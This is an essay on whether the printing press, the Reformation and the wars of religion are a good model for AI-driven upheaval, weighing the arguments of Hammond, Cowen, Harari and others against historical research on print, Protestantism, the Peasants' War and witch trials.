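# The Printing Press, the Reformation and the Wars of Religion as a Model for AI-Driven Upheaval

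## What is the argument, and who makes it about AI?

The print analogy is the argument that artificial intelligence will unsettle society as printing, on one common reading of history, unsettled Europe between about 1450 and 1650. On this reading, the press made copying cheap, which let critics of the Catholic Church reach readers whom the Church could no longer shield from them. The Church lost its hold on belief, rival believers fought each other on and off for more than a century, and their exhaustion led to a new order of sovereign states. The argument predicts that AI will have a similar effect. Today's authorities will lose control, a chaotic and perhaps violent period will follow, and the order that eventually emerges will look little like the present one.

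The writers who have pressed the comparison hardest draw different morals from it. Samuel Hammond, an economist, fears for the survival of the liberal state. Tyler Cowen, also an economist, thinks the upheaval was worth its price. The historian Yuval Noah Harari doubts that cheap information brings truth in the first place. All of them lean on the same few dates:

- **About 1450:** Johannes Gutenberg begins printing with movable metal type in Mainz.
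- **1517:** Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg, issues ninety-five theses against the Church's sale of indulgences, which promised remission of punishment for sin.
- **1524–25:** In the Peasants' War, peasants and some townspeople rise across the German lands, and the princes crush them.
- **1555:** The Peace of Augsburg lets each prince in the Holy Roman Empire choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory.
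- **1562–98:** Catholics and Calvinists fight the French wars of religion.
- **1618–48:** The Thirty Years' War devastates much of central Europe.
- **From 1642:** Parliament and Crown fight the English Civil War. Parliament wins and has Charles I executed in 1649.
- **1648:** The treaties of the Peace of Westphalia end the Thirty Years' War.

Luther's theses came sixty-seven years after Gutenberg's press, and the English Civil War came almost two centuries after it. Anyone who argues that the press caused these events has to explain the delay. Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known scholarly case for the link between the press and the Reformation, which historians still debate.

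### Institutions and transaction costs

Hammond, now chief economist at a Washington think tank, made the fullest case in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. Thomas Hobbes used the name Leviathan for a state strong enough to keep the peace, and Hammond uses it for a state that controls society through AI.

Hammond begins with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing, and work even on old photographs. Someone might spot a lump on a friend's thyroid in time to treat it. But homes and locker rooms were designed for people who see only visible light, so they would no longer provide privacy. Hammond says society could respond in three ways. People could change their norms and stop minding nakedness. They could adapt physically, with lead underwear and shielded walls. Or the state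 could ban the glasses and create an inspectorate powerful enough to enforce the ban. He rules out a general agreement not to use the glasses because people face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do. Everyone therefore ends up wearing them, even if all of them preferred the world before.

Hammond thinks the glasses are barely a metaphor, since software can already work out the positions of bodies in a room from disturbances in WiFi signals. The glasses make it easier to watch people, whereas printing made it easier to address many of them at once. Hammond connects the two through transaction costs, which are the time, money and effort it takes to find other people, bargain with them, monitor them and enforce agreements with them.

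The economist Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why firms exist. A company hires staff instead of contracting for every task when contractors are hard to find and monitor. In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond extends this to governments. A factory and its neighbours could in principle bargain over the smoke, but there are too many neighbours, so the state taxes the smoke instead. If the costs of bargaining and monitoring explain the present size and shape of governments, then a technology that changes those costs changes which governments can last. His best evidence is a study of the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. They compared places that got railways and telegraph lines at different times, and found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials.

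That finding supports the mechanism but is hard to square with Hammond's forecast. Railways and telegraphs made central government bigger, whereas Hammond expects AI, on balance, to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society. This is because private firms adopt AI faster and because constitutional rights bar the state from methods that employers can use. For example, an accused person may refuse to incriminate himself, but a job applicant can't, in practice, refuse to have his expression read by a hidden camera. The theory of transaction costs therefore gives a reason to expect institutions to change, but predicting the direction of that change requires another argument.

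Hammond names two bad endings. In one, a state restores order through total surveillance. In the other, the state collapses or shrinks to a few functions, and private organizations running on AI sell the security it used to provide. The two endings lie on either side of what Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor, in which state and society balance each other and liberty survives. Hammond uses New York's taxis as a small-scale model of the second ending. He writes that they went from about 90 per cent of trips to about 10 per cent in five years, and that control of the market passed from a public commission to competing apps. The example is weakened by the fact that the same commission licenses the apps' drivers and has set minimum pay for them since 2019.

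In the third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond calls it his "null hypothesis" that widely available AI will be at least as destabilizing as printing, which he credits with civil wars, uprisings and eventually the modern nation-state. In statistics, the null hypothesis is usually that nothing happened, and the burden of proof falls on whoever thinks otherwise. Hammond instead puts the burden on sceptics to explain why AI would disturb society less than printing did. That seems a fair enough way to organize one's expectations, but any weakness in the history behind the assumption also weakens the assumption, so it matters which history he has in mind.

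Hammond's main case is the English Civil War rather than Luther's Reformation. He places the war at the moment when printed output took off, long after the invention of the press. The King James Bible appeared in 1611, some thirty years before the fighting, and the first regular English newspaper in the 1660s. Print let religious dissenters find each other and made everyone more aware of how differently their neighbours thought. Then licensing broke down, so printers no longer needed an authority's approval before printing a text. Radical Protestants organized against the Church while Parliament was contesting the authority of the Crown. (Hammond dates the breakdown to 1643, a year into the war. Historians usually put it in 1641, which helps his argument, since a cause should come before its effect.) With England as the model, the argument is about a state losing control of an old technology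 during a constitutional quarrel, rather than a new invention striking an unprepared Church. That arguably makes it a closer match for a country like the United States. The series gives the continental wars only a few lines, in which Hammond says that states consolidated "around the time of" the printing revolution, a much weaker claim than that printing caused them to consolidate.

Hammond has since restated the view, at varying strengths. In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, an essay whose title alludes to Luther and which the blog Slackfeed reposted in 2025, he holds that even the best cases of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in AI's abilities, will probably bring state collapse or regime change. On the writer Razib Khan's podcast, he suggested that AI might matter as much as the printing press or, at the extreme, as much as photosynthesis. He was more careful in a paper with co-authors,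 *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which credits print and a growing merchant class with the record-keeping that made centralized government possible. The wars of religion also appear in the paper, but it does not attribute them to the press.

In *The Narrow Path*, a June 2025 podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond repeats the causal claim more cautiously, saying that the press "arguably precipitated" those wars, though he is still glad that books exist. He also says that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) would bring a transition as large as the one from the King James Bible to railways and the telegraph, "but probably one that's much more compressed in time". In a February 2026 interview with the research group Forethought, he discusses a concrete form of the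 trouble, in which a flood of filings overwhelms courts and regulators and private services take over some of what governments do.

The forecast depends heavily on this compressed timeline, which Hammond expects more than he argues for. Cowen (2026) was more cautious about speed in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July. He pointed out that Americans needed forty years to make good use of electricity. He expects AI to take less time than that, but thinks people and their habits will make it take much longer than the year or two that some in the industry imagine.

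### Was the press worth its wars?

Cowen had come to the printing press differently, while answering people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. His March 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, makes two claims that are easy to confuse.

Cowen's first claim is that printing was worth the harm it did. It enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also brought the Wars of Religion, a bloody seventeenth century and, much later, the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen writes that anyone redoing world history "would take the printing press in a heartbeat". His second claim is that nobody can foresee what AI will change, just as nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would change. He therefore considers every specific scenario, including extinction, a distant possibility. He adds that the long period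 of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so a quiet world is no longer an option. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander gives the example of an alien ship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Being unable to predict what it would do would be no reason for comfort. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a one per cent chance would not help, because the probabilities would depend on how the list's writer chose to divide the possibilities. He argues that track records don't settle the matter either, since the result depends on which one is used. About a hundred major inventions have failed to kill humanity, but on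 about a dozen occasions, by his rough count, a more intelligent species of early human has succeeded a less intelligent one, and the older species disappeared each time. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent.

This seems close to decisive against the claim about knowledge. Ignorance should lower our confidence in every forecast, including "we will muddle through". Alexander does make one mistake when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50 per cent probability. That number depends on how the statement is worded, which is the same fault he finds in the list of alien motives. He also doesn't address Cowen's premise that standing still is impossible, and the starship example doesn't refute it.

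The verdict on the past mostly survives the reply. Alexander's two track records do raise the question of why printing should be the precedent at all, but he never disputes that printing was worth its wars. He comes nearer in another post, on what gamblers call the Kelly rule, from which a reader at Astral Codex Ten quotes the line "you never bet everything you've got on a bet, even when it's great". The rule gives the share of one's money to stake in each round so that it grows fastest over many rounds. At even odds, with a probability *p* of winning, the share is 2*p* − 1. A gambler with a 75 per cent chance stakes half, and one with a 99 per cent chance still holds back 2 per cent, because a single total loss ends the game. (The same reader objects that the rule fits only people for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same.)

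The Wars of Religion were terrible, but Europe survived them and went on to benefit from printing. Printing is therefore a precedent for a heavy loss that a civilization can recover from. Alexander and Cowen's underlying disagreement is over whether AI's worst outcome would also be recoverable, and the history of printing cannot settle it. Cowen's two claims are also in tension. If nobody in 1450 could have foreseen the result, then the good result was partly luck, which makes it weak evidence about how AI will turn out.

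By July 2026 Cowen had moved some way towards worry. He told the DeepMind audience that one should be broadly agnostic about a change this big, and added, "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried." He still expected more good than harm from strong AI. In the same talk he made the forecast that comes closest to a literal Reformation. People already take their questions about scripture to language models, and he expects priests, rabbis and imams to lose some authority as the habit spreads. If even 2 per cent of people then use AI to compose their own sacred books, he expects "extreme religious diversity", though he does not predict that people will fight over these books.

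### More information and more truth

Hammond and Cowen both assume that printing spread knowledge, whatever else it did. Harari challenges that assumption in *Nexus* (2024). He describes a "naive view of information", which holds that enough information leads to truth, and that truth leads to both power and wisdom. On this view, the cure for error is more information, and even racism is largely due to a lack of facts. Prominent people have held this view. Ronald Reagan declared in June 1989 that "the David of the microchip" would bring down totalitarian control, and Bill Gates says in a blurb for the book that he used to think more information was always good, and that he was wrong.

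Harari argues that information mainly serves to bind people into large networks, and that shared fictions can do this as well as facts, or better. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were powerful despite being built on delusions, and the Axis came close to winning the war in 1941–42. The more honest network is therefore not guaranteed to win in the end.

Early printing is one of Harari's examples. According to reading notes on the book by Wink (2025), Harari contrasts Copernicus's treatise of 1543, which sold badly, with *The Hammer of Witches*, a witch-hunting manual of 1486 that was a bestseller. Harari concludes that an unregulated market in information "may well prioritize outrage over truth". He credits the scientific revolution to institutions that selected and corrected what people printed, including the Royal Society of London (1660), the French Academy of Sciences (1666) and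 the early journals. Unlike the Church, these institutions asked for trust on the unusual ground that they looked for their own mistakes. This positive half of his thesis does not depend on how much printing contributed to the witch-hunts.

The dates fit Harari's argument, since the academies arrived two centuries after the press. The press was still necessary, since the journals were printed, but Harari can accept this because he denies only that it was enough. If he is right, Cowen credits the press with work that the academies did, and the benefits of AI will also depend on whether anyone builds institutions that catch its errors. Harari thinks that will be harder this time, because he regards AI, unlike the press, as an agent in its own right.

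### The same comparison, made earlier about the internet

Writers were using Gutenberg to predict the effects of the internet long before they turned to AI. James Dewar of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in 1998 that networked computers would change society as deeply as print had, largely in unintended ways, and that governments should therefore leave the internet mostly unregulated. In 2009 Clay Shirky, a writer on digital media, applied Eisenstein's history to newspapers and expected the old business to fail before anyone knew what would replace it. Martin Gurri, a former CIA analyst, argued in *The Revolt of the Public* (2014) that people with access to rival sources of information would destroy the authority of governments and media without building anything in its place. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *The Square and the Tower* (2017), expected online networks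 to polarize people as print had, rather than create the global community Silicon Valley had promised. As of 2026, Dewar looks right about unintended effects, though fewer people now accept his advice on regulation, and Shirky looks right about newspapers. The polarization Ferguson expected and the revolts Gurri described both happened, but the revolts toppled mainly weak governments. China's rulers, as Hammond noted for the Foundation for American Innovation, watched the Arab Spring and tightened their control of the network. The internet has not led to anything like the Thirty Years' War, but this is limited reassurance because the web became free for anyone to use only thirty-three years ago, in 1993. Thirty-three years after Gutenberg's press, in 1483, Luther was just being born.

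## Did the press itself cause the Reformation?

The print analogy depends on the claim that printing weakened the Catholic Church, not just that the Church weakened after printing arrived. The strongest version of this claim is print determinism, the view that the press produced its social effects regardless of what people and institutions did with it. Critics have often attributed this view to Elizabeth Eisenstein, the American historian who did most to make the effects of printing a subject in their own right, but she rejected it. In the preface to *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, Eisenstein (1979) points out that her title refers to an agent of change, not the only one, and she calls it "absurd" to reduce everything else in the period to a shift in communications. She wanted to explain "why many variables, long present, began to interact in new ways".

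### Eisenstein's argument

Eisenstein dates the change from the spread of print shops through Europe's cities in the late fifteenth century, rather than from the invention in Mainz. She had sketched its effects in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968), the article that grew into her book. The most obvious effect was on output. A hard-working copyist finished about two books a year, while an early printed edition ran to between 200 and 1,000 copies. Scholars who had travelled from library to library could now keep many books in one room and compare them.

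Her most disputed idea is fixity, print's power to keep a text identical across many copies and over time. Copyists made new mistakes with every copy, so texts gradually changed. Printers repeated the same mistake in every copy, as in 1631, when London printers left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. But because the copies matched, an author could also print a list of corrections that fitted all of them, which was impossible with manuscripts.

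Fixity over time meant that books stopped disappearing. The manuscript of Lucretius's poem on atoms that an Italian book-hunter found in 1417 has since vanished, and the poem's survival depended on a copy until a printer issued it in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600. Scholars could then improve on their predecessors' work instead of piecing it back together. This cumulative correction is the core of Eisenstein's case about science. The French historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin had doubted that print sped up new theories, because Copernicus's treatise of 1543 had no second edition until 1566. Eisenstein answered that astronomers also encountered his work through the planetary tables that Erasmus Reinhold based on it in 1551. The same answer weakens Harari's point about the book's poor sales.

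She thought that print spread more than knowledge. Before 1500, printers issued fifteen editions of the magical writings credited to the Egyptian sage Hermes Trismegistus, and she warned historians against looking only for enlightenment.

Eisenstein's account of the Reformation begins before Luther. The Church was an early and enthusiastic customer of printers, and the first dated products of the Mainz presses were indulgences, which Luther would later attack. Kings meanwhile gave local printers the right to produce service books for the clergy, which loosened Rome's control over them. Once the quarrel began, fixity made it harder to mend, because each side's condemnations stayed in print for the next generation to read. In a 1977 lecture quoted in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004), she made the fairly modest claim that printing "ought to be considered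 among the causes" of the Reformation and of modern science. Her book deals mainly with people who read Latin and leaves political movements for another volume, so it offers little direct support for blaming the press for the wars of religion.

### Who made print reliable?

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian of science Adrian Johns attacked the idea that printing fixed texts. He argued that early readers had good reason to distrust print. Printers corrected pages in the middle of a run but still used the uncorrected sheets, so two copies of one edition could differ. Rivals reprinted whatever sold, often badly. A History News Network profile of Johns mentions the pirate editions of *Hamlet*. The 1603 edition, usually counted among them, has Hamlet say "To be, or not to be, I there's the point".

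Johns argues that people had to make print trustworthy. In London, the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, did much of this work. Its members entered titles in a register to establish who had the right to print them, and its officers searched shops for offending books. The Royal Society kept its own register to settle who had discovered what, and chose printers it could supervise.

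His best-known example is the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whom Eisenstein had used to show what fixity did for science. Tycho was a nobleman with an island, a castle-observatory and his own printing press, and when paper ran short he built a paper mill. According to *The Austin Chronicle*, which reviewed Johns's book, he delivered his observations by hand to educated noblemen and universities. His text stayed stable largely because he controlled the people who handled it. Even so, in 1588 he could not stop a former visitor, Nicolaus Reimers, from publishing a model of the planets that Tycho insisted was stolen from him.

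The example shows that fixity took work, but that work also depended on the press, since even obedient scribes could not have produced hundreds of matching diagrams.

Eisenstein and Johns debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. According to Williams, Eisenstein found Johns's book impressive in many respects and thought they agreed more than reviewers had noticed. She objected that he skipped over centuries, blurring the print shops of the 1400s with the industrial printing of the 1800s, and that he made the shift from manuscript to print seem unimportant. Johns replied that he too considered the beginning of print culture one of the most important episodes in Western history. He said he meant to supplement her book, but he thought her approach had faults that could not easily be fixed from within.

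Eisenstein had already conceded in 1968 that early printers perhaps could not produce standard editions in the modern sense. In a review four years after the exchange, Johns (2006) still credited people rather than the press with achieving uniformity, but he admitted that his side had produced no general history to rival hers. Peter Stallybrass, a literary scholar, writes that most specialists think Johns discredited her, but he argues that the effects of printing were even more revolutionary than she proposed.

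The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to divide the credit. It matters a good deal for science, where a wrong figure in a table can ruin a calculation.

### The long road to modern science

Cowen's verdict relies on a hopeful account of print, in which the press led to the Republic of Letters, the network of scholars who corresponded across Europe's political and religious borders, and that network led to the Scientific Revolution. The historian Ada Palmer described a slower and more accidental route in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* (2026).

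Palmer starts with the poet Petrarch, who lived through the Black Death and blamed Italy's misery on selfish rulers. He wanted to raise princes on the books that had formed the great Romans. His followers hunted for manuscripts and built libraries to do this. The princes fought worse wars than before, but the libraries survived. When Lucretius's poem resurfaced, perhaps two dozen people could read its difficult Latin. Palmer puts the number at 30,000 by 1600, after thirty printed editions, translations and explanatory notes. By then, about two hundred years after the library-building began and a century and a half after Gutenberg, medical students were asking whether atoms might explain disease, and Francis Bacon and Galileo were proposing to study nature in a new way.

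Her figure of 30,000 is presumably the number of copies, at a thousand per edition, not the number of readers. Still, the sequence is persuasive, and it makes the press one step among several. It also means that nobody who paid for the early libraries was trying to produce modern science.

Some effects on learning did come faster. In an article for the LSE Business Review, the economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report that the median professor at an Italian university earned about as much as a skilled worker before printing. Professors' salaries rose sharply after presses reached Italian cities in the 1460s and 1470s. Teachers of subjects such as anatomy and astronomy gained the most, and universities shifted their courses toward those subjects. But other things were changing in Italy in those decades, so the timing alone doesn't show that printing caused these changes.

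### Luther's pamphlets

The Reformation came so long after the press partly for commercial reasons. A printer had to buy expensive paper for a whole edition before selling a copy, and then find buyers scattered across Europe. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Gutenberg sold about seven Bibles and went bankrupt. That number is hard to believe, since the future Pope Pius II wrote in 1455 that the Bibles had buyers before they were finished, but Gutenberg did lose his workshop to a creditor. The trade flourished once it reached Venice, where a printer could give ten copies to each of thirty ship captains bound for different ports.

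Book prices also took time to fall. Dittmar and Seabold find that they fell by 2.4 per cent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or 1.7 per cent after allowing for changes in content and format. At those rates, a book in 1517 cost between about a fifth and a third of its 1455 price. Luther could therefore use a cheap, established printing industry that had not existed when Gutenberg began.

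Luther was slow to use the press. Printers in Nuremberg, Leipzig and Basel issued his theses in 1517 without asking him, and he turned only afterwards to pamphlets, the short, cheap booklets that became the main printed form of the early Reformation. His German *Sermon on Indulgences and Grace* (1518) was reprinted at least 26 times by 1521. The 4,000-copy first edition of *To the Christian Nobility of the German Nation* sold out in two weeks in 1520. In 1524, German presses printed some 2,400 pamphlets, or about 2.4 million copies if each had a run of a thousand. Edwards (1994), in *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther*, calculates that between 1518 and 1525 the presses produced more German works by Luther than by the seventeen other leading reformers combined. Over his lifetime, they issued nearly five times as many by him as by all his Catholic opponents.

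Carting books overland was expensive and there was no copyright, so a pamphlet usually travelled as a single copy, which a printer in the next town reprinted. Luther's message spread through this unauthorized reprinting, which Johns treats as a reason to distrust early print. The message did not need to arrive intact. Edwards stresses that burghers, peasants and priests found different things in the same text, and Luther could not make them read it his way. Fixity is important to the argument about science, but it mattered much less to the spread of Luther's message than print's low cost and speed.

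The obvious objection to crediting the press is that only 5 to 10 per cent of people could read. If the Empire had 12 to 16 million inhabitants, one year's pamphlets came to between one and a half and four copies per reader. Everyone else learned of Luther's ideas from sermons, songs and pamphlets read aloud. Luther wrote two dozen hymns in about a year, starting in mid-1523, and crowds sang Protestant songs as they marched through Magdeburg and Göttingen.

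Some historians conclude that the Reformation spread mainly through speech. Edwards replies that hardly any of these preachers had met Luther, and that they got what they preached from print, either directly or through someone who had read it. This seems right, and it makes print and preaching two stages of one process. But sales figures cannot show what listeners believed, and Edwards himself thinks that most people were at best spectators.

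The campaign was also short and largely German. Output dropped after the Peasants' War, as governments took charge of reform. Of the 3,998 printings of Luther's works in his lifetime, only 168 were in languages other than German and Latin. Only one of his works appeared in Swedish or Finnish before 1546, yet Sweden and Finland both became solidly Lutheran because the Swedish crown broke with Rome.

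### Rubin's test

Cities that had presses may have turned Protestant for some other reason, such as wealth or independence. In *Printing and Protestants* (2012), the economist Jared Rubin tried to separate the effect of the press from the effects of such factors. He compared cities across central and western Europe, recording whether each had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

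Before any adjustment, cities with presses were slightly less likely to be Protestant than cities without them. Printers had settled in large towns and in the seats of bishops, where the old Church was strong. After controlling for such differences, and for distance from Luther's Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform, Rubin finds a modest positive effect in 1560 and 1600. He finds no statistically significant effect in 1530, when it should have been strongest.

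But he could not measure everything. Towns where more people read before printing, for example, would have attracted printers and might also have been more or less open to Luther. Rubin therefore uses distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Early printers were Gutenberg's partners and apprentices, and the recipe for casting metal type was a trade secret, so the craft spread outwards from Mainz roughly in rings. A town's distance from Mainz affected its chance of having a press but should not have affected its religion in any other way.

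The calculation has two stages:

- Press = *a* + *b* × (distance from Mainz) + controls
- Chance of being Protestant = Φ(*c* + *d* × predicted press + controls)

The first equation predicts which towns would have a press, given their distance from Mainz and their other characteristics. The second uses that prediction in place of the actual presses, and the function Φ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If *d* is positive, towns that were more likely to have a press because they were near Mainz were also more likely to be Protestant.

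| Year | Effect of a press, with controls only | Effect with the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | Not significant | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 percentage points | 43.6 percentage points |
| 1600 | 11.0 percentage points | 28.7 percentage points |

Rubin (2014), the published version, puts the effect in 1600 at 29 points "at minimum".

The gap between the columns is uncomfortably large. Rubin explains it by the Church's demand for print, which drew presses to the towns most likely to stay Catholic and so hid their effect. That is plausible, but the gap would also appear if distance from Mainz affected religion in some way other than through printing. Mainz was the seat of Albrecht of Brandenburg, the archbishop whose indulgence sales provoked Luther. If his agents sold indulgences more aggressively near Mainz, distance from the city would be related to resentment as well as printing.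 Towns close to Mainz also had neighbours with presses, so the estimate may attribute the effect of several towns' presses to one. Rubin checked that distance from Mainz does not predict whether a town had a bishop, governed itself or was growing quickly, and he got broadly similar results when he counted presses within ten or twenty miles. Those checks help, but none addresses the indulgence sales. Another estimation method gives weaker results, with no significant effect for 1600.

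The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The finding also applies mainly to smaller towns in and around the Holy Roman Empire, where nearness to Mainz could decide whether a printer came. Italy, Spain and England do not contribute to the test because cities within each country did not differ in religion.

The link faded over time for simpler reasons. Rubin counts only presses founded by 1500, and many of the towns he classes as having none acquired one later. An early press helped a city turn Protestant, but rulers had more say in whether it stayed Protestant. After the Peace of Augsburg, princes chose the religion of their territories, and the Catholic revival won some towns back.

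### Competition between printers

Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied what besides having a press was associated with the spread of Protestant ideas in a town. They assembled data on printing in European cities from 1454 to 1600 and used the wording of book titles to classify religious works as more Protestant or more Catholic. Protestant ideas spread further in cities where several printers were competing just before Luther's theses than in cities where one firm had a monopoly. The cities with competing printers were also more likely to pass laws setting up public schools and poor relief.

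Lively, discontented towns might already have had more competition among printers. Dittmar and Seabold therefore look at what happened after printers died. A death changes who is competing in a town, and its timing is unrelated to the townspeople's religious views, except in an epidemic, which could kill printers and unsettle everyone's religion at once. They still found a link between competition and Protestant content.

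Competition gave printers a commercial reason to publish Luther. When one more firm entered a city, book prices there fell by 25 per cent. Printers who could no longer make much money on the standard titles looked for something different to sell, and Luther's writings were new and popular. A monopolist with steady orders from the bishop had less reason to risk printing them.

City growth seems to have followed a similar pattern. Dittmar had found earlier that cities with early presses grew faster afterwards. He and Seabold trace part of the difference to what printers produced, since cities that printed more manuals of commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping also grew more. All this counts against print determinism, because two towns with the same technology could get different results depending on how many people were trying to make a living from it.

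### Necessary or sufficient?

The printing press was not sufficient to cause a Reformation. Cologne, a major printing centre in the German lands, stayed Catholic, as did Venice. China and Korea had printed for centuries without anything similar happening.

It is harder to say whether the press was necessary, because a country could break with Rome without one, or with little help from one. The usual argument that it was necessary compares Luther with John Wycliffe in England and Jan Hus in Bohemia, who made many of the same complaints a century or more earlier. The Christian History Institute's *Preachers and printers* attributes their failure to the lack of a press. But Hus did not fail completely, since his followers established their own church in Bohemia before anyone in Europe printed with movable type, and kept it for some two centuries. Sweden, too, left the Roman Church with hardly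 any of Luther's pamphlets in Swedish.

It is much more doubtful that so many cities could have broken away so quickly without the press. The Church dealt with heretics by trial, which took time. Rome opened proceedings against Luther in 1518 and excommunicated him in January 1521. His writings had sold more than 300,000 copies by the end of 1520, according to a figure Rubin takes from an earlier historian, and condemning him could no longer take them out of circulation.

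Yet Luther also needed protection. Hus had travelled to the Council of Constance under a royal promise of safety, and the council had him burned in 1415. After the Emperor outlawed Luther in 1521, the Elector of Saxony hid him in a castle, where he translated the New Testament for the printers.

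## Did printing cause the violence, and what ended it?

Hammond and Cowen each link the press to the wars of religion in a sentence or two, but a press can help to split a Church without starting a war. The evidence for a direct link is strongest for the Peasants' War of 1524–25, whose rebels had a printed manifesto, and weaker for most of the later conflicts.

### The Peasants' War

The revolt began in June 1524 at Stühlingen, near the Black Forest, where the countess of Lupfen made her peasants gather snail shells for thread bobbins in the middle of the harvest. They sent the imperial court sixty-two complaints. Other villages wrote lists over the winter, and around the end of February 1525 Sebastian Lotzer, a furrier in Memmingen, condensed more than three hundred complaints into the Twelve Articles. In *Grievances and Demands*, Lotzer asked that each community choose its own pastor, that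 lords give back woods they had not bought, and that serfdom end, because Christ had redeemed everyone with his blood. The peasants promised to drop any article that someone could prove contrary to Scripture. Printers issued the Twelve Articles twenty-five times within weeks. *Summer of Fire and Blood*, a London Review of Books review of a new history of the war, gives a total of 25,000 copies, presumably based on a thousand per printing.

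The church historian Thomas Kaufmann argues in *Der Bauernkrieg* (2024) that there would have been no Peasants' War without rapid printing. He set out to explain why this revolt spread over large parts of the Empire and peaked within a few weeks, when earlier German revolts had stayed fairly local. After studying about 250 printed works connected with the war, he concluded that print turned many regional quarrels into a single event. The publisher of the English edition, *The German Peasants' War of 1525* (2026), advertises a weaker claim, that print made the war bigger than it would otherwise have been.

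The order of events favours the milder thesis. Peasants of the abbot of Kempten rose at New Year 1525, as the Oxford historian Lyndal Roper notes in *Emotions and the German Peasants' War of 1524–6*, two months before Lotzer wrote anything. In *How the German Peasants' War Exposed 16th-Century Europe's Fragile Foundations*, an extract from her history under review in London, she says rebels everywhere acknowledged the Articles, even when they did not know exactly what the document contained. But she insists that "this was not a revolt driven by the literate few".

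Roper's *Turbulence and the German Peasants' War of 1524–6* uses interrogations and chronicles to trace where the rebels went. At first, many moved in loops of twenty or thirty kilometres, about the distance to the nearest market, and news travelled with them. When a rumour spread in one part of Thuringia that a count was about to steal the peasants' animals, villagers rang the church bells and a man named Andris Schorlitz rode from place to place asking for help. None of this needed a press, but the printed Articles can explain why people in separate loops came to think that they belonged to the same movement.

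The peasants' opponents also used the press. In *Der Bauernkrieg*, a review of Kaufmann's book, Fuchs (2026) points out that most of the 250 works came from supporters of the Reformation or criticized the peasants. The most printed author was Luther, who told the princes to strike the rebels down. Kaufmann argues that Luther wrote this message as an addition to a pamphlet urging a peaceful settlement, and that the Dresden press of his enemy Hieronymus Emser printed the addition on its own, which made Luther look as if he had suddenly turned on the peasants.

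Large revolts had happened before printing. In 1381 English rebels rose in Kent and Essex, and within weeks there was trouble as far away as York and Shrewsbury. Schoon (2024), in *The role of news and rumour during the Peasants' Revolt, 1381*, studies how written and spoken news helped to drive that rising. In Germany, the Bundschuh conspiracies of 1493–1517 stayed small even though printers were already common. So a press was neither required for a wide revolt nor enough to produce one. Still, Marshall, in *Down with the Ox Tax!*, sees no real earlier parallel to the scale of the German peasants' revolt of 1525. By then the peasants had Luther's pamphlets and a shared list of demands, both of which the Bundschuh had lacked.

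The revolt also had older causes. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, traces it to the agrarian depression of the later Middle Ages, which had strengthened villages against their lords. Villagers who had already won self-government, as in Switzerland, mostly had no reason to revolt.

Roper estimates that the lords' armies killed between 70,000 and 100,000 people in little more than two months, perhaps one per cent of the population of the affected regions. The rebels committed one notorious massacre, of twenty-four nobles and their attendants at Weinsberg, but for most of the war they humiliated their lords without killing them. Nearly all the dead were therefore victims of repression, which complicates the use of 1525 as a warning about cheap communication. The war ended because cavalry and trained soldiers defeated farmers.

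The press had less to do with events in Münster, a city in Westphalia that Anabaptists, who baptized only believers old enough to choose, held from February 1534 to June 1535. Their preacher Bernhard Rothmann had a print shop. GAMEO's *Rothmann, Bernhard (ca. 1495- ca. 1535)*, an entry in a Mennonite encyclopedia, lists a declaration that he and his colleagues printed there in November 1533, while he still belonged to the movement's peaceful wing. But his best-known tract, the *Restitution*, appeared in October 1534, eight months after the radicals had seized the city hall and expelled everyone who refused baptism, by the dates in GAMEO's *Münster Anabaptists*. Thousands of Dutch Anabaptists had already tried to reach the city in March 1534. Rothmann kept writing for the press during the siege, until the bishop's troops took the city by force.

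### The witch-hunters' manual

Harari illustrates the harm that early printing did with *The Hammer of Witches* (*Malleus Maleficarum*), by the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries, but their courts had mostly left suspected witches alone. Kramer described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and explained to town judges how to convict them using torture and hearsay. Between 1450 and 1750, courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half.

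Three sociologists tested whether the *Malleus* made witch trials more likely. They recorded when each of 553 cities in Central Europe held its first witch trial between 1400 and 1679. About a quarter of the cities held one. For every year, they also counted the editions of the manual printed in the previous ten years. When that number rose from its average of about one to nearly three, the odds that a city would begin trials rose by 30 per cent. Roughly one city in a thousand began trials in a typical year, so the increase takes the figure to about 1.3 in a thousand.

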